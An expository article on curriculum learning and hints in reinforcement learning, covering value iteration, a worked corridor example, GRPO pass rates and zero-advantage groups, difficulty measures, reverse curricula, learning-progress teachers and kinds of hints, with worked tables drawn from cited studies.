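# Teacher-guided curriculum learning with hints in reinforcement learning

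## Tasks, students, teachers and hints

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards, without being shown the right action. It shifts towards the actions that have brought higher rewards. This works well when rewards are frequent and badly when they are rare, as they are on many hard tasks. For example, a program may be rewarded only when its proof is correct, or a robot arm only when it gets the peg into the hole.

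In teacher-guided curriculum learning, the program being trained, called the student, works through easier tasks before it attempts a hard one, called the target task. A teacher chooses the easier tasks and their order, which together form the curriculum. The teacher can be a person, a few lines of code or another trained model. Before a task, the teacher may also give a hint, which is information that makes the student more likely to succeed during training but is unavailable afterwards. Each task, or group of equally difficult tasks, is a stage, and a stopping criterion determines when the student moves to the next stage.

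### Decision problems, and how to solve a small one

The usual formal description of a task is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Training changes the policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state. A rollout is one complete attempt at the task. A policy's value function gives the expected total discounted reward from each state onward.

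Authors adjust the definition to their needs. In *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, Narvekar, Peng and colleagues (2020) leave out the discount factor because tasks in a curriculum usually end on their own. In *Multi-level meta-reinforcement learning with skill-based curriculum*, Yang and Maggioni (2026) let the discount factor vary from step to step.

Take a grid of two rows and three columns, with the goal in the top right-hand cell. The student moves one cell up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall leaves it where it was. Entering the goal pays 1 and ends the rollout. Every other move pays 0, and γ is 0.9. Value iteration is a method that finds the best policy by filling in a value for each cell. All the values start at 0. On every sweep the method works out what each action in each cell would be worth, using the values from the sweep before, and keeps the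 largest:

new V(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γ × old V(s′)]

Here P is the transition probability, R the reward, and the sum runs over the possible next states s′.

| After sweep | Top left | Top middle | Bottom left | Bottom middle | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

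A fourth sweep changes nothing. The values now give the best policy, which is to enter the goal if it is adjacent and otherwise step to the neighbour with the highest value. The same method works when moves have random outcomes, though the sums are longer. If one move in five fails and leaves the student where it stood, a cell beside the goal is worth 0.8 after the first sweep and 0.944 after the second, and its value approaches 0.976 with further sweeps. In that case, one stops sweeping when the changes become too small to matter.

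Value iteration spreads values backwards from the reward, one cell per sweep, however unlikely a wandering student would be to reach the goal. It can do this because it has the transition probabilities and rewards. A reinforcement learner usually lacks them and has to find the reward by exploring. Narvekar and colleagues distinguish methods that estimate values from experience, methods that adjust the policy directly, and methods that do both. But if the goal is the only source of reward, none of these methods has any reward to learn from until a rollout reaches the goal.

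### A corridor of twenty choices

In a simple example, a student walks down a corridor with 20 junctions and turns left or right at each one. Only one direction is correct, and a wrong turn looks exactly like a correct one. At the end, the student receives a reward of 1 if every turn was correct and 0 otherwise. This is an extreme case of sparse reward. A student that turns at random succeeds with probability (1/2)^20, or once in 1,048,576 rollouts on average. It learns almost nothing from failures, since they all return the same 0. Even a student that never repeated a failed sequence would need about half a million rollouts on average.

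A teacher can build a curriculum of four stages. The first is a corridor of five junctions with a reward at the end, which a random student reaches once in 32 rollouts. The second has ten junctions, but the student has already learned the first five, so it has only five new turns to guess and again succeeds once in 32 rollouts. The third and fourth stages add five junctions each. If a single success is enough to learn a stage, the whole corridor takes about 4 × 32 = 128 rollouts.

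A hint can also make the task easier without shortening the corridor. If the teacher reveals the first 15 correct turns and leaves the last five to the student, the chance of success is again 1 in 32. Yang and Maggioni use "hint" in this sense, for something that restricts the set of policies the student has to search. But the student may have learned only the last five turns and read the first 15 off the hint. In that case, it would succeed without the hint once in 2^15 = 32,768 rollouts. The teacher could instead reveal ten turns next, then five, then none, and the total would again be 128 rollouts.

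The example overstates how much the teacher helps. A neural network learns by small adjustments and generally needs to succeed in the same way many times. If each stage took 50 successes, the total could rise to 6,400 rollouts. The student in the example also forgets nothing. If it repeated each old turn correctly only 90% of the time, it would get all 15 old turns right in 21% of rollouts in the last stage, and its chance of success would fall from 1 in 32 to about 1 in 155.

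Transfer is the effect that training on one task has on learning or performance in another. In the corridor, transfer is perfect because the correct turn at each junction is the same in every stage. If the early turns in the long corridor differed from those in the short one, the student would have learned to make wrong turns, and the curriculum would have done harm. Researchers call this negative transfer. The corridor also lets the teacher divide the task at any point, give a reward at the fifth junction, and supply 15 correct answers on request. Few real tasks allow this so easily. A proof, for example, has no clearly marked intermediate points at which to give a reward.

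The case for a curriculum depends on the student being weak and the feedback being sparse at the same time. The unaided student in the corridor faces both problems. If a wrong turn ended the rollout immediately, the student could correct one junction at a time and learn the corridor in about 11 rollouts without a teacher. If the student instead began with a 90% chance of turning correctly at each junction, it would get through the corridor about one time in eight.

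### Where the idea came from

Animal trainers used a form of curriculum learning, called shaping, before reinforcement learning researchers did. *Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting Zoo Sheep* repeats a definition of shaping as the differential reinforcement of successive approximations to a target response. The trainer rewards a rough version of the behaviour, then only a better version, and so on. The word first appeared in the psychologist B. F. Skinner's article "How to Teach Animals", though descriptions of the procedure are older.

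The famous case dates from 1943, when Skinner and two students, Keller Breland and Norman Guttman, tried to teach a pigeon to bowl in their spare time during a wartime project. According to Peterson's *When B.F. Skinner Discovered Shaping*, Skinner operated the feeder switch himself and rewarded the bird for looking at the ball, then for touching it, then for pecking it. Skinner recalls in *Cumulative Record. Chapter 11* (B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2022) that the result so impressed Breland that he left psychology to train animals commercially. In terms of the corridor, Skinner moved the reward to a place the bird could reach by accident, then moved it back a step at a time.

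Accounts of curriculum learning in computing usually begin with Jeffrey Elman, who in 1993 trained a neural network on a simple grammar and concluded that it learned successfully only if its capacity started out limited and then grew. Rohde and Plaut seriously questioned that conclusion in 1999. *Curriculum Learning* (Bengio, Louradour and colleagues, 2009) named the general idea and formalized it, defining a curriculum as a sequence of training distributions in which the weight on any example never falls, the variety of examples keeps growing, and the last distribution is the target one.

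In Bengio and colleagues' best-known experiment, a network with three hidden layers learned to classify small grey images of rectangles, ellipses and triangles. The easy set held only squares, circles and equilateral triangles. The network trained first on the easy set and then on the full set, for at most 256 passes through the data in all. Over 20 random starts, the lowest test errors came from switching at pass 128, the latest switch they tried. They had tuned the settings for the network without a curriculum, which gave that network an advantage. To test whether the curriculum network did better only because it had seen more examples, they also trained a network on both sets mixed together, and it did significantly worse than the curriculum network.

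That is decent evidence that order matters, but it comes from supervised learning, where every image has a correct label, so even a hard image provides a direction for adjusting the network. In reinforcement learning, a hard task with a sparse reward may give the student no learning signal, so the order of tasks can determine whether learning starts at all. The size of the effect with shapes is therefore not a reliable estimate of its size with corridors.

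Narvekar and colleagues defined a curriculum for reinforcement learning in 2020. Their running example is Quick Chess, a series of games for children that starts with only pawns on a five-by-five board, adds the king, and works up to full chess. They treat a curriculum as a graph in which each point is a task or a batch of experience drawn from tasks. Arrows show the order in which the points must come, and every path ends at the target task. The simplest and most common curriculum is a plain list of tasks.

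They divide the field into generating intermediate tasks, sequencing them, and transferring what the student learns from one to the next. At the time, people still did most of the sequencing by hand, though some automatic methods already tracked learning progress, the rate at which the student's score on a task changes. Training usually stopped when performance levelled off or after a fixed number of attempts.

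### Language models and checkable answers

Most of the recent work on hints concerns language models. A language model answering a question fits the definition of an MDP well enough. The state is the question plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the policy is the model. When a program can check the final answer, as with a sum with a known result or code that must pass tests, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model receives this reward only once, after hundreds or thousands of tokens. The reward is therefore sparse, as in the corridor example, but the student starts out far better than random.

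Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used such a reward to train a language model in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. They rewarded correct final answers and a prescribed format, without constraining the reasoning in between. The model's average score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* thought that this work might have influenced almost all reinforcement learning on language models in 2025.

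Their algorithm was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each problem, the model produces a group of G rollouts, often eight, and the checker scores them. A rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, and most versions then divide this difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update makes the tokens of rollouts with positive advantages more likely and those of rollouts with negative advantages less likely, within limits that keep the model from changing too much at once.

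Suppose that two rollouts out of eight are correct. The mean reward is 0.25, and subtracting it gives the correct rollouts 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. Dividing by the standard deviation of 0.43 turns these into advantages of about 1.73 and −0.58. If all eight rollouts are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is 0. Such a zero-advantage group takes as much computing as any other, but its rewards don't change the model.

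How often this happens depends on the pass rate p, the fraction of rollouts on the problem that succeed. If rollouts are independent, all G succeed with probability p^G and all G fail with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance of a useful group is what remains:

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

With G = 8 the formula gives these figures:

| Pass rate p | Chance of a useful group |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.2% |
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 83.2% |
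| 1/32 (the corridor with 15 turns revealed) | 22.4% |
| 0.001 | 0.8% |
| 1/1,048,576 (the corridor without help) | 0.0008% |

The curve is flat in the middle and falls steeply at the ends. *DRIFT* (2026), a training method that sorts problems by difficulty, accordingly treats pass rates between 0.2 and 0.8 as the region where GRPO works reliably. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* that for small p, the chance that a group is useful is roughly G × p. Larger groups are therefore no more efficient. At p = 0.001, a group of 64 is useful 6.2% of the time, compared with 0.8% for a group of 8, but it needs eight times as many rollouts. With either size, the model produces about a thousand rollouts for each success.

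The waste is large in practice. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, had a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, attempt each of 37,970 mathematics problems eight times before any training. On 51.4% of the problems, its answers were either all wrong or all right. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EP-GRPO*, examined the logs of a complete training run with groups of eight and found zero-advantage groups in 58.77% of its 16,882 steps. The share rose from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% late in the run, so further training did not fix the problem. Both figures combine problems that are too hard with problems that are too easy, and only the hard ones call for a hint.

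Models sometimes learn to solve hard problems without help. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, describe problems that stay unsolved for many training steps and then become solvable quite abruptly. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on the same 1,024 problems for ten steps, returned to the point where first successes were most frequent, and reran the training from there, changing only the random sampling. In one set of reruns, an average of 120 problems went from no success in 64 rollouts to at least one, while 116 went from at least one to none. Some of these changes are due to chance, since a problem with a true pass rate of 1 in 64 produces no success in 64 rollouts more than a third of the time. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the corridor's assumption that one success is enough.

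In the same experiments, wrong answers showed more uncertainty in their opening tokens when the model was about to solve the problem than when the problem stayed unsolved. Zhu and colleagues used this difference to give graded advantages to failures in all-wrong groups, which lets the model learn from those problems without a teacher. On the 2024 and 2025 editions of the same mathematics examination, the chance of at least one success in 256 rollouts (pass@256) rose by 10.0 and 6.6 points.

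Koyluoglu points out that no method of selecting problems creates a learning signal on a problem with a pass rate of zero. A hint can, because it changes the pass rate. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) does this by giving the model the opening part of a reference solution, much like the 15 revealed turns. The success rate rises almost steadily with the length of that opening, though a longer one sometimes doesn't help. A hint can also be a remark, such as "try factoring the left-hand side", which Xia and colleagues contrast with a hint that writes out the factors. Either may turn an all-wrong group into a mixed one. The model won't have these hints when people use it, so a success with a hint is useful only if it also raises the pass rate without the hint.

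## Putting tasks in order of difficulty

In the corridor, harder stages had more junctions. Few tasks have such a convenient measure of difficulty, and curriculum designers use at least four: the number of steps from the start to the goal, the number of skills the task combines, the student's current pass rate, and the amount of training the student needs to master the task.

### Four measures that disagree

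A designer can usually count steps and skills before training starts. *When Does Closed-Loop Curriculum Adaptation Help GRPO?* (2026) does this with Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the student has to reach a target using each given number exactly once. Each puzzle contains two to five numbers, and that count is its difficulty throughout training. More numbers mean more possible expressions to search.

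A lower pass rate indicates a harder task, though the rate depends on the student as well as the task. But eight rollouts are usually too few to distinguish a problem that the student solves once in 30 attempts from one that it never solves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) therefore measures difficulty by the number of attempts the student needs to get its first correct answer, averaged over three runs of up to 256 attempts. It calls a problem easy if the student solves it on the first attempt, medium if by the 8th, hard if by the 32nd, "frontier" if by the 256th, and "beyond" if the student never solves it.

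Training time is the most direct measure and the least convenient, because nobody knows it until the student has learned the task.

These measures can rank the same tasks differently. Suppose a student faces three tasks. The first is a corridor with 12 junctions, where it already turns correctly 95% of the time. The second is a door with 64 buttons, only one of which opens it, and the student has no idea which. The third is to fetch a key and use it on a lock, which takes eight steps in all. The pass rates for the corridor and the door follow from these descriptions, but the pass rate for the key task and the training times are invented.

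| Task | Steps | Skills | Current pass rate | Rollouts needed to master it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 12 | 1 | 0.54 | 800 |
| Door | 1 | 1 | 0.016 | 300 |
| Key and lock | 8 | 2 | 0.25 | 2,000 |

The door is the easiest task by steps and the corridor is the hardest, but pass rate reverses that order. Although the corridor has the highest pass rate, the student would have to turn correctly 99.1% of the time at every junction to raise it to 90%. By training time, the door is the easiest and the key and lock are the hardest. The key and lock are also the hardest by skills. Pass rate can be misleading about whether training will help. A student that has to guess a coin toss has a pass rate of 0.5, which is ideal for producing useful groups, but no amount of training will raise it.

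Some designers combine measures. In *Offline-Online Curriculum RL for Multimodal Reasoning* (2026), GPT answers each question ten times. Questions that it always gets right go into the first stage if the reasoning is short and into the second if it takes four steps or more. The third stage holds questions that it gets right more than once but not always, and the fourth holds those that it gets right once or never. The step count separates questions that have the same pass rate. However, the pass rate is GPT's, not the student's, so a question in the first stage may still be hard for a much smaller model.

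### Fixing the order in advance

The simplest curriculum is a list that a person writes down. It needs no measurements during training, and anyone can inspect it. *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues, 2017) explains that the person has to choose the right task order, mastery score, and share of easier tasks to keep mixing in so that the student doesn't forget them. The Countdown study mixes tasks by drawing puzzles from a bell curve over the difficulty levels. The centre of the curve moves from easy to hard, and a wider curve includes more of the neighbouring levels.

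Matiisen and colleagues put five tasks in order of difficulty for a student learning to navigate mazes in the video game Minecraft. The tasks began with a single room containing a target, went on to two rooms with lava or a wall between them, and ended with four rooms. The student trained for 200,000 steps on the first task, 400,000 on each of the next three and 600,000 on the last. The first task was meant to teach it that the target brings a reward, but was too easy. The student could collect almost the same reward by circling backwards around the room, without learning to look for anything. The researchers added a penalty for moving backwards, which fixed most runs, and discarded some of the others. Such a failure is easy to miss because the student still scores well on the task.

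A program can also set a fixed order by measuring every problem's pass rate once before training, though the measurements may go out of date as the model learns. Li, Chen and Lu (2026) tested this in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, using a 1.5-billion-parameter language model and GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. They sorted the 7,473 training problems from easy to hard by the model's pass rates before training and kept to that order. Late in training, the next 500 problems had an average pass rate of 0.40 in the original measurements and 0.56 when measured again. The best test accuracy, averaged over three runs, was still 65.2%, compared with 64.4% for ordinary training, so the outdated order did no visible harm.

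One reason is that the ranking changed less than the pass rates did. In a separate run, Li and colleagues followed 1,495 problems and found a correlation of 0.81 between the first ranking and the last. The set of problems in any one difficulty band was much less stable. Of the 270 problems that started with pass rates between 0.375 and 0.625, only 56 were in that band at the end. 53% of all the problems changed direction at least once, becoming easier and then harder or the reverse, but that figure may partly reflect sampling noise. Li and colleagues estimated each pass rate from 32 rollouts and ignored changes smaller than 0.125, which is exactly the standard deviation of the random changes for a problem whose true pass rate stays at 0.5. When they doubled the threshold, the share fell to 5%.

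The student model may also not need a teacher to order its tasks. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) analyses mathematically how a model learns from a mixture of shorter and longer problems. If the mixture covers the range of difficulty smoothly, the model progresses from easy to hard by itself, because success at one level makes the next level learnable. If the mixture has large gaps in difficulty, the model stops improving for a long time and then improves abruptly. In that case, a teacher would help more by supplying the missing intermediate tasks than by reordering the existing ones. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) found no consistent difference between easy-to-hard order and ordinary sampling on deductive reasoning.

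### Working backwards from the goal

If a task has a clear goal state, the teacher can make easier versions by starting the student close to it. Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, used this idea to teach a simulated robot arm to put a ring on a peg and to turn a key in a lock, with a reward only for success. Their procedure begins with the goal itself as the only start state and then repeats four steps:

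1. Take short sequences of random actions from the current start states, and record the states that the arm passes through.
2. Choose 200 of these as new start states, and add 100 from earlier rounds so that the student doesn't forget them.
3. Train the student from these 300 states.
4. Keep the states from which it succeeded between 10% and 90% of the time, and return to step 1.

The procedure resembles value iteration but doesn't need the transition probabilities. It measures closeness by random actions because distance in space is misleading. A ring beside the foot of the peg is a few centimetres from its destination, but the arm still has to lift it over the top. When Florensa and colleagues added a penalty for distance from the goal, learning on the key task became considerably worse.

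Without the curriculum, the student succeeded from about 10% of start states in the ring task and 2% in the key task, mostly those in which the ring was already on the peg or the key was almost in place. With the curriculum, it also succeeded from a wide range of distant states. Removing the 10–90% filter and taking random actions from every start state slowed learning, but the results were still better than without a curriculum, so both the backward expansion and the filter contributed.

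The teacher must be able to place the student in any state, know at least one goal state, and get from the goal back to the original start states by random actions. The first requirement can be met in a simulator but may not be on a real robot. The third can't be met when actions are irreversible, as in cooking an egg.

Reverse curricula can have problems even on reversible tasks. *Adaptive Curriculum Generation from Demonstrations for Sim-to-Real Visuomotor Control* (2019) argues that random actions are unlikely to reach the difficult states, and instead works backwards along a recorded demonstration. Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Parallelized Reverse Curriculum Generation*, point out that each round's start states may be a biased sample, which can make the student overfit to them or slow the expansion.

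*FlashRFCL* (2026) still uses demonstrations. It starts the student near the end of each one and moves the start back a little whenever the most recent rollouts have succeeded. Once the student can complete every demonstration from the beginning, a second curriculum trains it from start states outside the demonstrations. This method avoids the random search but requires demonstrations, which Florensa and colleagues did not need. For a language model, revealing the opening of a solution has much the same effect as moving the start state.

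### Following the student's progress

Matiisen and colleagues proposed that a student should practise most on the tasks where its score is changing fastest. Scores are flat on both mastered and impossible tasks, so the student spends little time on either. Nobody has to rank the tasks or decide what score counts as mastery.

They described four versions of the method. The simplest, the Online algorithm, keeps a number Q for each task, which is a running average of recent changes in the score. Every Q starts at 0, and the algorithm repeats these steps:

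1. Pick the task whose Q is furthest from 0 or, with a small probability ε, pick any task at random.
2. Train the student on that task for a while and record its score.
3. Subtract the score from the last time the student trained on that task. The difference is r.
4. Replace the task's Q with α × r + (1 − α) × Q, where α is a number between 0 and 1. A larger α gives more weight to the latest change.

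Suppose that the tasks are a short, a medium and a long corridor, that the student starts with a score of 0 on each, and that α is 0.5. The researchers used 0.1, but a larger value makes the example shorter. With invented scores, nine rounds might go as follows:

| Round | Corridor | Previous score | New score | r | New Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short (random pick) | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.200 |
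| 2 | Short | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.300 |
| 3 | Medium (random pick) | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.200 |
| 4 | Short | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.150 |
| 5 | Medium | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.350 |
| 6 | Medium | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.175 |
| 7 | Medium | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.088 |
| 8 | Short | 0.80 | 0.30 | −0.50 | −0.175 |
| 9 | Short | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.163 |

Rounds 4, 6 and 7 achieve nothing, because a running average takes time to fall after the score levels off. While practising the medium corridor, the student forgets much of the short one, which shows only when the teacher returns to the short corridor in round 8. The teacher then stays there because the algorithm ignores the sign of Q. If it had picked the highest Q, the short corridor would have ranked last, at −0.175. But this protection against forgetting is incomplete, because if the score had fallen by 0.15 instead of 0.50 in round 8, the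 new Q would have been exactly 0.

The teacher might pick the long corridor at random, but if the student fails every time, the corridor's Q remains 0. A teacher that chooses tasks by learning progress has no reason to choose one until the student has had some success on it.

Real scores are also noisy. If the teacher scores a task on ten rollouts and the true pass rate stays at 0.5, the difference between two successive scores has a standard deviation of 0.22. The teacher could therefore keep choosing the coin-toss task. Two of the other versions reduce the noise by fitting a straight line to several scores and using its slope. The last one stores recent score changes for each task, draws one at random for each, and picks the task with the largest change drawn.

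In *TEACH*, Chaudhary and Behera (2026) replace scores with the student's own estimate of its expected reward. Their teacher favours goals for which this estimate has varied most over a recent window. They argue that a window is less sensitive to noise than a simple difference, and they report better results than earlier methods across 11 simulated robot and maze tasks. Under this rule, the teacher should stop favouring a task decided by chance, such as a coin toss, once the estimate settles, but an estimate that fluctuates without improving would still look like progress.

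Matiisen and colleagues tested their algorithms on two problems. In the first, a network learned to add decimal numbers of up to nine digits. This was supervised learning, and they measured how many training steps the network needed to reach 99% accuracy. When the teacher chose only the maximum length of both numbers, the versions that ignored the sign of Q beat both uniform sampling and the best existing handmade curriculum. When it chose the length of each number separately, the handmade curriculum was hard to beat and uniform sampling did nearly as well.

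In the second problem, the Minecraft maze, a student that trained only on the four-room maze made no progress, and one that trained on an even mixture of the five tasks progressed slowly. The automatic teacher did about as well as the handmade list. These results come from three runs per method, not counting discarded runs. They suggest that choosing tasks by learning progress can save a person the work of tuning a list, but they don't show that it finds a better one.

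### Choosing tasks as a decision problem

Each task changes what the student can learn next, so *Learning Curriculum Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Narvekar and Stone, 2018) treats the curriculum as its own MDP. The state is the student's current policy, represented in practice by its parameters. An action is a task to train on, and training produces a new policy, with some randomness. The reward is the negative of the training time, and the process ends when the student reaches a set score on the target task, so the best curriculum policy gets the student to that score soonest. Unlike a fixed list of tasks, this policy can choose a different next task if the student has learned less than expected.

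In tests on both a grid with keys, locks and pits and the video game Ms. Pac-Man, the teacher learned curricula that got the student to the target score sooner than direct training did. On the grid, these curricula were about as good as those from an earlier method that needed descriptions of the tasks. In Ms. Pac-Man, they were much better than those from another earlier method. The teacher could also work with stages of only five games each, since it could choose the same task again if the student needed more practice.

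The drawback is that training the teacher takes a lot of computation, because it learns from complete training runs, each with a fresh student. Suppose it needs 100 runs, each as long as training directly on the target, and ends up with a curriculum that halves the training time. Another 200 students would have to use that curriculum to save as much training time as the teacher used. Any teacher trained by reward has some version of this problem.

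The learning-progress algorithms avoid this computation by considering only the next step. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel, 2026) gives conditions under which this is the best possible choice, assuming perfect estimates of progress. All tasks must matter equally, training on one task must not immediately affect performance on the others, and it must not change how much the student can gain from later training. The last two conditions rule out transfer, which every curriculum depends on.

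Their remedy is to ask a language model, before training starts, which tasks are likely to help with which others. The answers form a network of tasks, with each link weighted between 0 and 1. A task's "downstream potential" is the sum of the importance of each unsolved task it leads to, multiplied by the strength of the best path to that task. A path's strength is the product of its links' weights, multiplied by a discount κ for each link. For example, if collecting wood leads to making a table with weight 0.8, the table leads to a pickaxe with weight 0.5, and κ is 0.9, the path from wood to pickaxe has strength 0.9² × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.324. The teacher multiplies a task's recent learning progress by a combination of its own importance and its downstream potential.

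For a given task, the language model also lists the tasks a student should be able to do before direct practice is likely to help. This gives the teacher a reason, which past progress can't provide, to try a task on which the student has never succeeded.

Pappalardo and colleagues tested the method in Craftax, a survival game, with 256 goals described in words. After about 1.5 billion steps, the student reached the dungeon in 44% of attempts, collected 64 pieces of wood in 17% and placed a furnace in 79%. With learning progress alone, the figures were 2%, 0% and 0%. Training only on the target gave 0% on all three targets. The results varied widely between the five runs. On a fourth target, defeating a skeleton, the method mainly helped the student succeed sooner.

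The comparison makes the language model look somewhat better than it is. Only the target task counted as important, so the version without downstream potential couldn't favour one auxiliary task over another. When all 256 goals counted equally, the two methods performed equally well, unless the student could use behaviour learned for other goals as a subroutine. In that case, the average success rate was 31.3%, compared with 25.5% for learning progress alone. The method also doesn't account for harmful effects of one task on another, so it can't predict forgetting.

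### Filtering problems by pass rate

For language models, developers often use a much simpler method. They measure the model's pass rate on every problem and discard the problems it almost always or almost never solves, because these would mostly produce zero-advantage groups.

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's technical report on one of its models, describes the whole process. NVIDIA first ran the model on all its training tasks and removed those with a pass rate of 100%. It then chose problems with pass rates around a target, which it lowered steadily during training, while keeping the proportions of mathematics, coding and other subjects fixed. When progress levelled off, it measured the pass rates again with the best version of the model and built a new curriculum. In NVIDIA's comparison, random sampling biased the model towards easier tasks, while the curriculum gave stable learning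 across subjects.

Other developers choose different cut-offs. *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* (2025) keeps mathematics problems with pass rates above 0 and up to 0.8, but sets the upper limit at 0.4 for instruction following. *AdaCuRL* (2025) removes problems with pass rates below 0.05 or above 0.95, then introduces harder ones as the average reward rises. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes training environments with adjustable difficulty, which the developers initially set so that the model succeeds half the time.

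The best target pass rate can be below one half. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) describes a teacher that adjusts its target during training. The target settled at about 0.43 with groups of four rollouts, 0.29 with groups of eight and 0.18 with groups of sixteen. By the formula for useful groups, 86%, 94% and 96% of groups would give a usable signal at these settings. Larger groups thus let the student work on harder problems without wasting many rollouts.

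Li and colleagues tested the target directly. One student trained throughout on medium problems, which it currently solved three to five times out of eight. Another moved through five bands of increasing difficulty, from problems with five to seven successes to those with one to three. Averaged over three runs, the first student scored 64.5% on the test. The second scored 65.9% after the fourth band, where it solved problems two to four times out of eight, but fell to 64.1% after 100 more updates in the hardest band. Its 1.4-point lead after the fourth band is about 19 of the 1,319 test problems, and the simple fixed order had already reached 65.2%. Still, the second student's score rose and then fell in all three runs.

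*GLM-4.5* (2025), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, describes a larger jump in difficulty. After a stage of moderate problems, the developers switched to problems that the model had failed eight times out of eight but could solve at least once in 512 attempts. In a test on a smaller model, the switch raised scores on a mathematics competition above the level where they had stalled with moderate problems. If a problem's pass rate were still 1%, a group of eight attempts would be useful only 7.7% of the time, so the switch probably depends on the first stage making many of these problems easier for the model.

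The same report describes a curriculum that raised the limit on answer length at each stage, rather than the difficulty of the problems. It backfired because the model had already learned to write very long answers, and the stages with short limits made it unlearn this. Its performance dropped early and never fully recovered, so training at the full length from the start worked better.

Measuring pass rates takes a lot of compute. Li and colleagues ran 32 rollouts on each of 7,473 problems, or 239,136 in total, which is four times as many as a full pass through the training set with groups of eight. Running eight rollouts per problem takes less compute but is less reliable. A problem with a true pass rate of 0.5 falls outside the band of three to five successes 29% of the time. *expo* (2026) keeps a running average of each problem's pass rate from rollouts that training produces anyway. This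 adds almost no compute, but the estimate for a problem goes out of date if the student hasn't seen it for a while. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025) combines results from several models with difficulty ratings by human experts, and updates them from rollouts during training.

Problems with a pass rate of 0 are the hardest to judge. *P1-VL* (2026) notes that they may require difficult reasoning or may be malformed, and a wrong answer key can also make every attempt fail. The GLM-4.5 developers required at least one success in 512 attempts and used only problems with verified answers. Comparing the results of a weak and a strong model can also help. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) runs each model 16 times on every problem and drops those that the weak model solves at least 15 times. It also drops mathematics problems on which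 the strong model does well but only slightly better than the weak one. If the strong model solves a problem that the weak one never does, the problem is probably sound, and the student may only need help to get started.

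## Choosing what a hint reveals

A teacher can make the corridor with 20 junctions easier in several ways. It can remove the wrong turn at some junctions, or start the student with a policy that already favours certain turns. It can call out a turn now and then, pay a bonus for good turns, or reveal the first 15. It can also give a general idea, such as that the correct turns follow a pattern. Any of these can raise the chance of success, but they differ in how much harm the teacher does when it is wrong. Suppose that it is wrong about junction 7:

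| Kind of hint | What it changes | Effect of the error | Can it put the best policy out of reach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted actions | The turns the student may take | Every rollout fails | Yes, until the teacher lifts the restriction |
| Initial policy | Where learning starts | The student rarely tries the right turn | Only if that turn starts with probability 0, but learning may be very slow |
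| Action advice | Single turns | The advised rollouts fail | No, if the advice runs out and the student keeps exploring |
| Extra reward | What the student is paid for | The student may prefer the bonus to the exit | Yes, unless the bonus has a particular form |
| Start of a solution | Where the student takes over | The hinted rollouts fail | No, if the student also practises without it |
| General idea | What the student reads first | The student looks for the wrong pattern | No, on the same condition |

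### Fewer actions or a better start

Removing actions shortens the search most, and the student can still learn an optimal policy as long as every state it can reach keeps at least one of its best actions. In the grid of two rows and three columns, where the goal is in the top right-hand cell, the teacher can forbid moving left or down without lowering the value of any cell. If it forbids moving up, a student in the bottom row can never reach the goal, and the value of the bottom right-hand cell falls from 1 to 0. More training won't reveal the mistake, because the student never gets to try moving up.

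A teacher that is less sure can put the same belief into the student's initial policy. If the student starts with a 1% chance of turning correctly at junction 7 and makes no other mistakes, it reaches the exit about once in 100 rollouts and can learn from those successes. A starting chance of one in a million would have nearly the same effect as a ban. Developers of language models often set the initial policy by supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce written solutions token by token.

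### Advice on single actions

Action advice overrides the student's choice at particular steps without changing which actions are available. *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) treats advising as a decision problem for the teacher, which at each step either recommends an action or gives no advice. The teacher has a finite advice budget, and the student always follows the advice. After the budget runs out, the student learns without advice. If its learning method would have found the best policy without a teacher, bad advice can delay the student from finding it but can't prevent it.

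How best to spend the budget was the question for Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*. Their teacher was a program that had already learned the task. It could watch the student's states and actions but had no access to its internal workings. They compared four rules:

- Early advising gives advice in the first states the student meets, until the budget is gone.
- Importance advising saves the advice for states where the choice of action matters.
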